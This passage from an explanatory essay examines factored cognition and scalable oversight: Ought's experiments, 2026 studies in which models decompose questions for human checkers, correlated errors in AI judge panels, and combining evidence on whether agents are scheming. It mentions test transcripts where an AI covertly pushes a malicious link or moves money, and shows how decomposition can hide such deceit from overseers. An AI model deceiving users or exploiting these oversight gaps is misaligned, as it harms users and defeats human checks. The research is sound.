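He grants that some problems divide well. A production line splits a car into jobs that strangers can do, and a market for interchangeable parts lets a manufacturer ignore how its suppliers work. But he thinks such cases are rare, because a good division needs an interface, a boundary that lets people on one side ignore what happens on the other, and people are bad at inventing new ones. The success of production lines therefore doesn't help much with using factored cognition to oversee AI, which requires dividing every sub-problem that comes up. Failing to divide even one can spoil the result.

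Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary working life. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to close that gap. He has seen the same problem when product designers work with programmers. Some government offices exist to pass information up to one person who decides, much as an HCH tree would, and he finds them no less dysfunctional than other offices.

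An engineer who agreed with him wrote that teams of ten succeed because the members constantly explain things to each other, until they share much of the same understanding of the project. They need this because a problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing the software. If the job went to a hundred people with a tenth of the time each, he wrote, the project would collapse. If he is right, such a team works because several of its members come close to understanding the whole, and limiting each person's context would prevent that.

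Wentworth also pointed to Ought's relays. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that one person, often the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the puzzle in a single turn. This account is second-hand and doesn't fit every puzzle. On one called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

### Do organisations fail because their members want different things?

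Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of HCH who shares many of Wentworth's doubts about it, thought the comparison with organisations did not prove enough. People in a company have different interests, and they are too expensive for the company to add coordinators without limit. Copies of one person share the same interests and, in the imagined tree, are free. Dai had studied the economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient. He said they all depend on people wanting different things, and that most of the inefficiencies disappear without that assumption.

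Wentworth had read some of the same theory and drawn a different conclusion. He thinks the harder problem is information, for instance finding out whose work made the difference. He had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly wanted the same thing and did not try to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion said that during the pandemic his shared house spent hours each week negotiating what its members could safely do. It then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped. Everyone had been honest, but they had lacked an easy way to tell each other how much a risk mattered.

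Dai accepted the example but did not think it settled the matter, because workers in a tree with unlimited free labour can negotiate for hours. He asked why shared interests and free labour together would not be enough.

Part of Wentworth's answer is that messages can spread because they are persuasive, whether or not they are true. For example, a worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is convincing enough, the worker above passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive go furthest because workers select among them each time they combine answers. The top worker may therefore receive an extremely persuasive message that is false, even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions. Adding free labour makes the problem worse because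 more workers produce more of these messages.

Dai's reply doesn't cover this problem, which can arise without selfish workers or a limited budget. Neither Dai nor Wentworth measured how often it would happen. That depends on what may pass between workspaces and whether anyone can check it. In the Towers of Hanoi, a worker returns a move and a position, which leaves no room for an appeal. The top worker in the bridge tree reads free text and can't test it. Wentworth said that he would be far more optimistic about a tree whose workers could run experiments, and that careful people who knew about the danger might avoid it.

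### What small failures show about large trees

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted before anyone played that relays would do badly. He expected them to be more than fifty times slower on one puzzle, taking about 1,500 ten-minute turns. He was still hopeful about large trees of AI models, because identical copies could all use one carefully designed way of working together. After a hundred rounds of amplification in which each worker can ask two questions, the model would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that everything changes at some enormous size.

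The result of four solved puzzles out of 40 should not change many minds, since Shah predicted poor results and still expected large trees to work. Ought looked for tasks where success would have been impressive, and failure at such tasks is weak evidence against the idea. Some of the losses in its experiments would also matter much less at scale. If a tree takes twelve times as long as one person on a question that one person can answer, using it is not worthwhile for people, but the delay is perhaps acceptable for copies of a model working on questions that no one can answer alone.

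Other losses would remain however many workers took part. When the notes took ten minutes to read, the next player had no time left to add anything, and a thousand more players would have had the same problem. The worker at the top of a tree faces a similar limit. That person has fifteen minutes to make a first division of the problem that leaves out nothing essential, whether there are thirteen workers below or a billion. In a later exchange, Wentworth made the related point that if the first question fails to convey what the person at the top wants, nobody lower down can correct it, because only that person knows.

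So small experiments can test this part of a very large tree, and Ought had built software for running them. Some participants, called oracles, could see all the background and directly answer the sub-questions that people could obviously have divided further. This left the difficult divisions to workers with limited context, and nobody had to run the millions of workspaces underneath. If practised workers persistently failed at those divisions on many kinds of problem, that would be strong evidence against trees of any size. Ought's sessions in 2018 were too few and too short to show such a failure, and it soon turned to experiments in which people judged the steps of arguments that others had written.

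## Can judges who each see one step tell a sound argument from a bad one?

From March 2019, Ought's participants divided up the judging of finished answers instead of the tasks themselves, a method Ought called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives as one reason that a Sudoku takes a while to solve, but someone else's solution takes only a minute to check. A participant who would earlier have had to list all the nouns in a sentence now chose the better of two proposed answers. In the bridge case, an AI could write the whole recommendation in any way, and each of thirteen people would check one line of it.

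Ought had three other reasons. First, if a person or a model can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them rather than rebuild them from small pieces, as long as somebody can judge the results. Second, dividing the work had turned out to need extremely large trees. Ought could have let oracles fill in most of a tree while an opponent picked the branches where division looked most likely to fail, but that would already have been close to judging an argument. Third, a model can be trained to imitate records of people dividing a task, but those records don't measure how bad an imperfect imitation is. A judge who says which of two answers is better gives the model a score to learn from.

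### Two experts and a judge who cannot read the review

The first of these experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide, for instance, what the reviewer thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question began a new round in which another judge chose between two new answers. The experts could argue as they pleased, but they could not misquote the review or misstate where a quote came from. The questioning stopped when a judge chose an answer without asking another question.

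By October 2019 Ought had not shown that judges who each see one step can reliably tell a sound argument from a bad one. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without answering the question at the top. To keep trees small, Ought let the two experts pick one branch to argue about and concede the rest. It had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only the game's rules or album reviews. Even skilled people sometimes misread a question or a text, so a malicious expert could win because of one person's mistake. Ought's first remedy was to give the same piece to several people and let them vote.

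During this period, William Saunders of Ought proposed having the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard form before anyone judged it. Saunders and his colleagues then ran an experiment that worked much the same way, and Ought published the results in January 2020.

### Judging an argument about a film

An expert at Ought read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure the claim was true, or at least 90 per cent sure it was false. Either way, the expert built the best argument for it as a "claim tree", in which a few sub-claims supported the claim and short quotes from the review supported each sub-claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttals that could only be quotes, for instance one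 showing that a supporting quote was out of context.

Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, whereas a judge in a debate between AI systems usually follows the whole exchange. Some judges saw the main claim with its sub-claims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the sub-claim was. At least four people judged each step.

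A claim passed only if the judges found every step in its tree likely to be valid. This rule makes sense if an argument for a false claim must contain a faulty step, because a judge who checks that step can catch the error.

The experiment produced 51 trees. Ought analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments in all, more than half of them on the full trees, which had 4.2 steps on average. For comparison, some judges saw only a claim, and others saw a claim with quotes but no sub-claims.

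The judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to guess, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. So the claims did not give themselves away. When Ought looked for the settings that worked best for each kind of tree, it got these results:

| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
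|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| One step of the full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Precision is the share of passing claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that passed, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly. (The first two rows add up to all 51 trees, although Ought wrote that it had restricted its analysis to 49.) Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims. On the full trees, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

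### How much depends on the settings

These results depend on two settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data. The first is which estimate to use when several people judge the same step, such as the median or the 25th percentile. The second is how high that estimate must be for the step to pass. Ought searched for the pair that let through the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.80.

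The table shows how much such a search can overstate a method's performance. Judges who saw no argument reached a precision of 1.00, because with the right settings two true claims passed and no false ones did. The figures for the full trees must be somewhat inflated too, because there were only 49 trees and so many settings to choose from.

The scores also fall quickly when the settings change. When three quarters of the judges had to give a step at least 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. When the median judge had to give a step at least 75 per cent, precision was again 0.60 and recall was only 0.25. The best settings for the full trees used an estimate close to the lowest one for each step and required it to reach just 23 per cent. In practice, a single judge who found a step very implausible could cause the claim to be rejected.

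The estimate that a quarter of judges fell below (the lower quartile) worked better than the average because most judges were too generous. Their average estimate was usually above 50 per cent, even for claims that the experts had written as false, and they disagreed widely about the same step. In the Towers of Hanoi, extra votes could make errors as rare as anyone liked, because each copy of the model nearly always chose the right move. Here the average judge leaned towards accepting false claims, so averaging more judges' estimates would only have confirmed the mistake, and the few who objected were more informative. When Ought used the lower quartile, nine of the trees for false claims had at least one step rated under 25 per cent, compared with one of the trees for true claims.

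When one weak step is enough to reject an argument, true claims fail too often. Suppose judges accept a sound step four times out of five, and their mistakes on different steps are independent. A tree of 4.2 steps then passes only about 39 per cent of the time, which is close to what Ought found. A tree of 100 steps would pass about as often only if judges accepted 99 out of every 100 sound steps. Ought hoped that accuracy would improve as trees became deeper, but its results didn't show whether full trees did better than quotes alone.

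### How false claims got through

Ought also read through the trees that went wrong at the setting with a precision of 0.60. It counted nine false claims that had passed, although its figures for precision and accuracy fit only eight. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One argument claimed that a film features a group of high-school activists. It rested on two quotes from a review: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these quotes can reasonably infer that the activists are teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere identified one of them as a college graduate. But the rebutting expert could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence about the activists' ages was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Ought put the probability of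 the claim at more than 60 per cent given only the quotes, but less than 10 per cent given the whole review.

A judge who accepted that step may have judged it correctly. The problem was how the quotes related to a text that the judge could not see, so the assumption behind the rule failed. More judges, or more careful ones, would not have helped.

The other example was a false claim that judges could have caught. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Four sub-claims supported it: that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of them states that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the political statement in particular.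 The reviewer was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

Judges had everything they needed on the page to notice this gap, since the question was whether the four sub-claims were enough to support the claim. They missed it, probably because the sub-claims share so many words with the claim that they seem to cover it. The second expert could rebut only with quotes, and so could not explain that the argument had left something out. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, with evidence and further rebuttals of their own. It had not tried this, and warned that it couldn't be confident that any of its remedies would work.

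Ought counted 12 true claims that the judges wrongly rejected. In six of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review described a woman named Ruth who has to put up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck spews smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. Readers of the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes the film, but no sentence says so, and an expert cannot easily show it in a few short quotes. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

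### What the experiment left open

Ought listed further weaknesses in its design. Its staff knew the experiment's purpose, and the same person wrote both a claim and the argument for it, choosing claims that suited a tree of this size. All the claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to conclusions that require more inference. Some people judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded those who said it had affected them. Judges of a step from sub-claims to the main claim could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for judges who saw only quotes, so any advantage of the full trees might come partly from extra reading.

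The result is weak evidence that judges who see one step can reject many bad arguments, and fairly good evidence that they disagree a lot, even about a one-page film review. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong. In a comment, Wei Dai asked whether this was Ought's final update, because the results did not seem very conclusive and Ought did not seem to have reported any of the further experiments it had talked about. Ought had finished its factored evaluation work at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which was at first a tool for forecasters.

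### When a model writes the steps

Ought's experts chose how to divide each argument and always kept the claim at the top. By 2026 a language model could do the dividing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) as a way to combine people's judgement with that of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They wanted to see whether the combination could do better than either alone, which is possible if people and the model make different mistakes.

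The experiment used questions on which the model was least confident. The model split each question into subtasks, answered each one, and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. When the rating was below 0.8, a person hired online supplied an answer. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it made about nine subtasks per question and passed fewer than two to people. These participants were not domain experts, and unlike Ought's judges, they could see the original question and all the subtasks.

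Xu and colleagues compared the results on 122 questions with those of people who answered the same questions without help. The percentages in the paper look dramatic, but the groups were small, so the table gives the number of correct answers.

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | People with subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension on long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
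| Facts that require a web search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on reading comprehension, but this is weak evidence about people judging pieces, because the model did nearly all the work itself and passed only 0.5 per cent of the subtasks to people. The fact-search questions are better evidence. People answered nearly half of those subtasks, and the method beat both people alone and the model alone. A typical question asked for a politician who took up a post in the same year as some other event. Such questions divide well because each fact can be looked up separately. However, the gain of 10 points on 20 questions was only two more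 correct answers.

Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on the science questions. Many of them required considering several facts about a molecule together, and most participants lacked the expertise. In some cases the model answered every subtask with high confidence, passed none to people and still got the final answer wrong, and combining the answers could not reveal the error. Part of the fall may come from how the study presented the questions. The correct answer was always the first option, and unaided people picked it 38 per cent of the time on these questions, compared with 21 per cent on other multiple-choice questions, which may have inflated their accuracy.

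### How the question about deception disappeared

On the deception questions, participants read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. People alone were right on nine of the 17. With subtasks, none of the answers was right, although random guessing would almost certainly have got a few right. The paper's introduction reports no change in accuracy, but its detailed results show falls of 57, 17 and 100 percentage points on the three datasets.

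Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one transcript, an AI tutor gives gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence and passed none to a person. In a third, the model did check the false claim that the assistant was promoting, but the two subtasks it gave to people were about sources and other possible motives, and neither covered whether the assistant was being deceptive.

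The model had divided up the subject matter of each conversation, and none of the conversations was about whether the assistant could be trusted. Judges could have confirmed all ten answers about gardening and still learned nothing about the link. Participants could see the question about suspicious behaviour at the top, but the interface let them answer only the subtasks. Ought's fixed form avoided this particular failure because its judges always had to say how likely a claim or sub-claim was, and the final verdict was always about the main claim.

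The model's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes either. On the deception datasets as a whole, it was no higher when the model was right than when it was wrong, so a rule that sent people only the subtasks the model was unsure about could not work. On two of the three datasets, people received less than 5 per cent of the subtasks.

It is also unclear how independent of the model the participants' answers were. The paper states in some places that they saw the model's proposed answers next to the subtasks, and in others that they did not. This matters because the paper attributes the lack of over-reliance on the model to participants not seeing its answers.

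### Keeping the question in view

As a remedy, the researchers proposed telling the model what kind of question it was dividing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study that several of them worked on, partly did this. It had Google's Gemini first state the overall objective and explain why each subtask mattered to that objective. Gemini answered each subtask several times and used the level of agreement among its answers as its confidence. Participants could edit the confident answers and had to fill in the rest. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or put together a final answer for the participant to review.

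This study was much larger, with 3,957 questions on topics relevant to AI safety and 416 participants across all its conditions. The majority answer of people using the new method was right on 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with 62.5 per cent for people without help. That small overall gain came with a loss that matters more for oversight. When Gemini on its own got a question wrong, people without help were right 36.2 per cent of the time, but people with subtasks were right 21.8 per cent of the time. On questions that Gemini got right, people were 11.5 points more accurate with subtasks than without help.

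So the method mostly moved people toward the model's answers, including its wrong ones. People could have corrected Gemini on about 13 questions in every 100 without help, and on about 8 with the subtasks. On detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, which an overseer should reject, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent.

One likely reason is that participants had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and 86.5 per cent of sessions had no blank subtasks. Participants were mostly reviewing answers, and it is easy to agree with an existing answer. But Shi and colleagues did not establish that the method caused the change, because they recruited people for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning them at random. Gemini also answered the questions separately for the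 comparison, with web search for some of them, so those answers could differ from the ones it gave participants.

This also matters for Ought's experiment, although Ought used no AI model. Ought got its best results by going by the most sceptical judge of each step. If every judge had first seen a model's confident verdict, fewer might have been sceptical, and the averages suggest that the others would have let more false claims through. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict. They cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only the evidence. Ought's judges likewise saw quotes for and against a step, with no recommendation.

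## Can every step be right and the decision still be wrong?

The judges in these experiments made mistakes, and so did the models. Suppose that nobody in a divided process makes any, and that nobody tries to deceive anyone. A short argument then shows that the decision at the top has to be right. It needs two premises:

1. Every answer at the bottom of the tree is right.
2. Whenever a joining step receives only right answers, it gives a right answer.

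The proof is by induction, going up the tree one level at a time. In the bridge tree, the nine workers at the bottom give right answers, by the first premise. Load, Traffic and Cost therefore receive only right answers, so their own answers are right, by the second premise. Top then receives three right answers and gives a right one. The same argument works for a tree of any finite depth. If every tree with k or fewer levels gives right answers, so does every tree with k + 1 levels, because its top step joins answers from trees with k or fewer levels.

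The argument also implies that if the closure is wrong, at least one of the thirteen steps is wrong. Ought (2020) relied on this in its rule for accepting claims about films.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a real decision only if the steps meet its premises, which are demanding. Each step must be right, and a worker's approval doesn't guarantee that, because the worker may not have seen everything relevant to the step.

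### Nearly right, a hundred times

Anyone reading an inspection report can make a mistake. Suppose that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and that errors are independent. Thirteen steps will then all be correct about 88 per cent of the time, and a hundred steps about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In Christiano's imagined tree of 1.1 billion people, even an error rate of one per billion steps would leave only a one-in-three chance of no errors.

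An error in one step can make the final answer wrong. In tests by EleutherAI, an AI research group, models often made a single mistake and carried it through to the final answer.

The 37 per cent is the chance that every step is right, but a decision can be good even if some steps are wrong. If Load 2 misreads 100 tonnes as 103, the city still closes the bridge, because the beams should hold 120. The figure also assumes that the errors are independent. If a hundred steps, each 99 per cent reliable, only ever fail together, they are all right 99 per cent of the time. If no two of them ever fail together, exactly one is wrong every time. So we can infer little about the whole from the reliability of each step until we know how the errors are related.

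Induction also fails if we replace "right" with "probably right". If Load, Traffic and Cost each independently have a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 34 per cent. Top could reason perfectly from three answers that are each probably right and reach a conclusion that is probably based on at least one mistake.

In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described a similar problem, now known as the preface paradox. An author has checked every sentence in her book and has good reason to believe each one. She also writes in the preface that some mistakes surely remain, since every book of that length has some. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

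One common answer is that belief comes in degrees. The author can be 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred sentences and 63 per cent sure that at least one is wrong, without contradicting herself. But this answer only works for a tree if workers report their doubts along with their answers. Load 2 reports "100 tonnes" without a confidence level. A mayor who knows that thirteen people each endorsed their own step may have good reason to trust each step, but much less reason to believe that all thirteen are correct.

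### When asking again helps

The usual remedy is to repeat each step and take a vote. This worked in the million-step run because the model rarely got the same step wrong more than once. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model do the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times.

Researchers have since found much less independence on questions that call for judgement. They measure it with a formula from survey statistics. If n judges vote and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The correlation is 0 when one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when the judges always err together. When ρ is above 0, the result approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so adding more judges eventually adds almost no information.

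*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine AI models from seven families. The models had to classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Number of independent votes it is worth |
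|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 questions, and its best member was right on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models agreed on 319 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those. However, Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and the dataset includes many questions on which people disagree. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore be reasonable minority readings.

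Hossain and colleagues found that the three strongest models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even though they came from different companies. They were still the most accurate panel in the study, at 93.3 per cent on 400 comparisons. A mixed panel of eleven models had nearly three times as many effective votes but reached only 91.5 per cent. A panel of good judges who share mistakes can therefore beat a more varied panel with weaker members.

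A majority vote can reject a right answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

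Voting at each step therefore helps against slips, such as a misread digit, but does little against a misconception that the voters share. It also can't correct errors in the material they read. If the last inspector overlooked a crack, nine careful readers of the report will all say 100 tonnes. Each has done the step correctly, but the first premise is still false.

### Ten studies and one gauge

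Shared errors cause a different problem at the joining steps, where someone has to judge how strong several pieces of evidence are together.

Suppose the city wants to know whether the steel in the bridge is sound, and starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. An engineer tests it with an electronic gauge. There is a 50 per cent chance that the gauge works, in which case its reading is always correct. Otherwise it is stuck and shows "sound" whatever the steel is like. Sound steel therefore always reads "sound", and unsound steel reads "sound" half the time. Since a "sound" reading is twice as likely if the steel is sound, it doubles the odds that the steel is sound, from 1:1 to 2:1.

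Suppose ten engineers each do such a study, and all ten get a reading of "sound". If they used ten different gauges, unsound steel would give this result only if all ten gauges were stuck, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. The odds that the steel is sound are then 1,024 to 1, so the city is 99.9 per cent sure. If all ten engineers borrowed the same gauge, unsound steel would give ten readings of "sound" half the time, so the odds are still 2 to 1 and the city is only 67 per cent sure.

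Every study in the second case is right. Each engineer reports that the test doubles the odds, which is true of each test taken alone, so a judge who sees one study should endorse it. The person who combines the studies receives ten identical answers but can't tell whether to multiply them, because that depends on whether the engineers used the same gauge, and nobody asked them which one they used.

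In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to an argument about AI safety. They work at the British government's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate as an oversight method. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. People or the agents would then combine many papers into one estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

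In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent has written ten papers that each give some evidence against scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory may be wrong, anyone who treats the papers as independent will be much too confident, even if each paper's uncertainty estimate is correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of a model share their training and because links between papers are harder to spot when there are more of them.

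Checking the papers two at a time would not find every link. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other without any pair being correlated. For example, if you toss two fair coins, you can record how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two tells you the third.

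They conclude that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate and amplification, don't deal satisfactorily with correlated uncertainty when recombining the parts. Debate, for example, breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, which nobody can combine correctly without knowing how they are related.

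This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it seems to apply more strongly to debate than to amplification. A person who combines answers in an amplification tree can ask further questions, including what the ten papers have in common, but they have to think of asking, and the workers below have to be able to answer. Bowkis and colleagues note that the founders had discussed this difficulty, Christiano in 2020 and Irving in 2022.

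Some remedies have been suggested. Safety engineers already draw diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which, and these help with the links that people know about. An agent could also pick out a few key papers, which makes the evidence easier to combine but means trusting the agent's choice. Or it could write a small number of new studies that capture what the whole collection shows. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were.

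### Three judges and a contract

Majority voting can itself create a conflict, even when every voter reasons perfectly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour would breach a contract of that kind.

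| | Was there a valid contract? | Would the behaviour breach such a contract? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's opinions are consistent with each other. But a majority says there was a valid contract, a majority says the behaviour would breach it, and a majority says the defendant isn't liable. Together, these verdicts contradict the law, which all three judges accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

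The problem extends beyond majority voting. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgements into complete and consistent group judgements if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, gives everyone equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

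A tree with voting at each step avoids the contradiction by breaking the last condition. The judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and a joining step then works out the verdict from the results, so nobody votes on the verdict. The tree returns "liable", but it would have returned "not liable" if the judges had voted on the whole case as one question, because two of the three would have voted that way. The outcome depends on how finely the question is split, even though the judges' opinions are the same either way.

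We can't tell from the votes alone which verdict is wrong. Suppose each judge is right about each issue 70 per cent of the time, independently. If the defendant is liable, voting on the two issues separately reaches the right verdict about 61 per cent of the time, compared with slightly less than half the time for voting on the whole case. If there was a valid contract but no breach, voting on the issues separately wrongly finds the defendant liable 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the whole case. On these assumptions, voting on the issues separately is better at identifying defendants who are liable and worse at protecting those who are not.

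The dilemma shows that a majority can endorse each step while a majority rejects the decision. This matters for a method that promises outcomes built from steps people have endorsed. HCH avoids the dilemma if every worker is an identical copy of one person who gives the same answer each time, because copies who agree can't produce clashing majorities. But identical copies share all their misconceptions, so voting adds nothing. More varied workers would correct more of each other's errors, but their majorities could clash.

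### What no step contains

A joining step can also fail because nobody asked the right question. Suppose the fire station and the hospital are on opposite sides of the old bridge, and fire engines weigh as much as lorries. All nine answers at the bottom of the tree can be right, and Top can weigh load, traffic and cost sensibly, but the closure order may still make no exception for fire engines.

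Top's step looks right given the three answers it shows, but its judgement holds only if nothing else important bears on the case, and Top can't check that from the page. Load's arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because no new fact about the city could change 1.5 times 80.

A tree can lead to a wrong decision even if every step is correct, because it answers only the question at its top. Suppose the city runs two trees in the same week, one for the old bridge and one for another bridge with the same traffic. Each tree finds that closing its bridge would send 400 lorries a day to the ring road, which can take 600 more. Either closure would be right on its own, but closing both would send 800 more lorries a day to the ring road and jam it.

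A decision can become unfair in a similar way. A city might have ten bridges that are slightly too weak, be able to afford to strengthen five, and be free under the rules to choose which ones. It strengthens the five on the wealthy west side and closes the five on the poorer east side. There may be a decent reason for each choice, and a reviewer who saw one bridge at a time would have no grounds to object, because the unfairness shows only when someone compares all ten.

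Dishonesty by someone outside the process can also be invisible in any one step. Suppose a contractor sends the city forty invoices, each about 3 per cent above the original estimate. One such overrun is ordinary. But if honest work is as likely to come in under the estimate as over it, the chance of forty overruns in a row is about one in a trillion. The fortieth invoice on its own looks no more suspicious than the first. Splitting a conversation into gardening questions hid a pattern of deceit in much the same way, so the model missed the malicious link. A dishonest author who knows how the checkers divide an argument can deliberately exploit such gaps, but the failures in the bridge examples don't require anyone to do so.

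### Adding a step that asks about the whole

A defender of factored cognition can reply that none of this counts against it, because a tree can always include another step. Someone can ask whether the closures treat both sides of the city fairly, or whether the ten studies used the same gauge. Once someone has asked about a feature of the whole, they can split that question like any other. If the new steps meet the two premises, the proof applies again.

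This reply is often right, and the extra step may need little context. To find the contractor's pattern, a worker needs only a plus or minus sign from each of the forty invoices. To check fairness, a worker needs ten lines that give the side of the city and the outcome. Neither worker has to read the underlying cases, because a short summary is enough to show a feature of the whole if it contains the right details.

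But the workers below have to supply those details, and they supply only what someone asks for. An engineer who reports that a test doubled the odds won't mention the gauge's serial number unless asked. Shared assumptions in research are harder to find, because a worker who reads one paper may not notice an assumption that the paper never states. Comparing every pair of papers takes 45 comparisons for ten papers and 499,500 for a thousand, and it still misses dependencies that appear only in larger groups.

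The haulier's question about sending lorries across one at a time needs a different kind of context, because it connects Load 1's sensor readings with the purpose of the closure, which only Top knows. To connect them, a worker needs both on one page, and whoever prepares that page must already suspect that the two are related. The bridge tree is small enough to give a worker in full, but with a larger tree somebody has to choose what to include.

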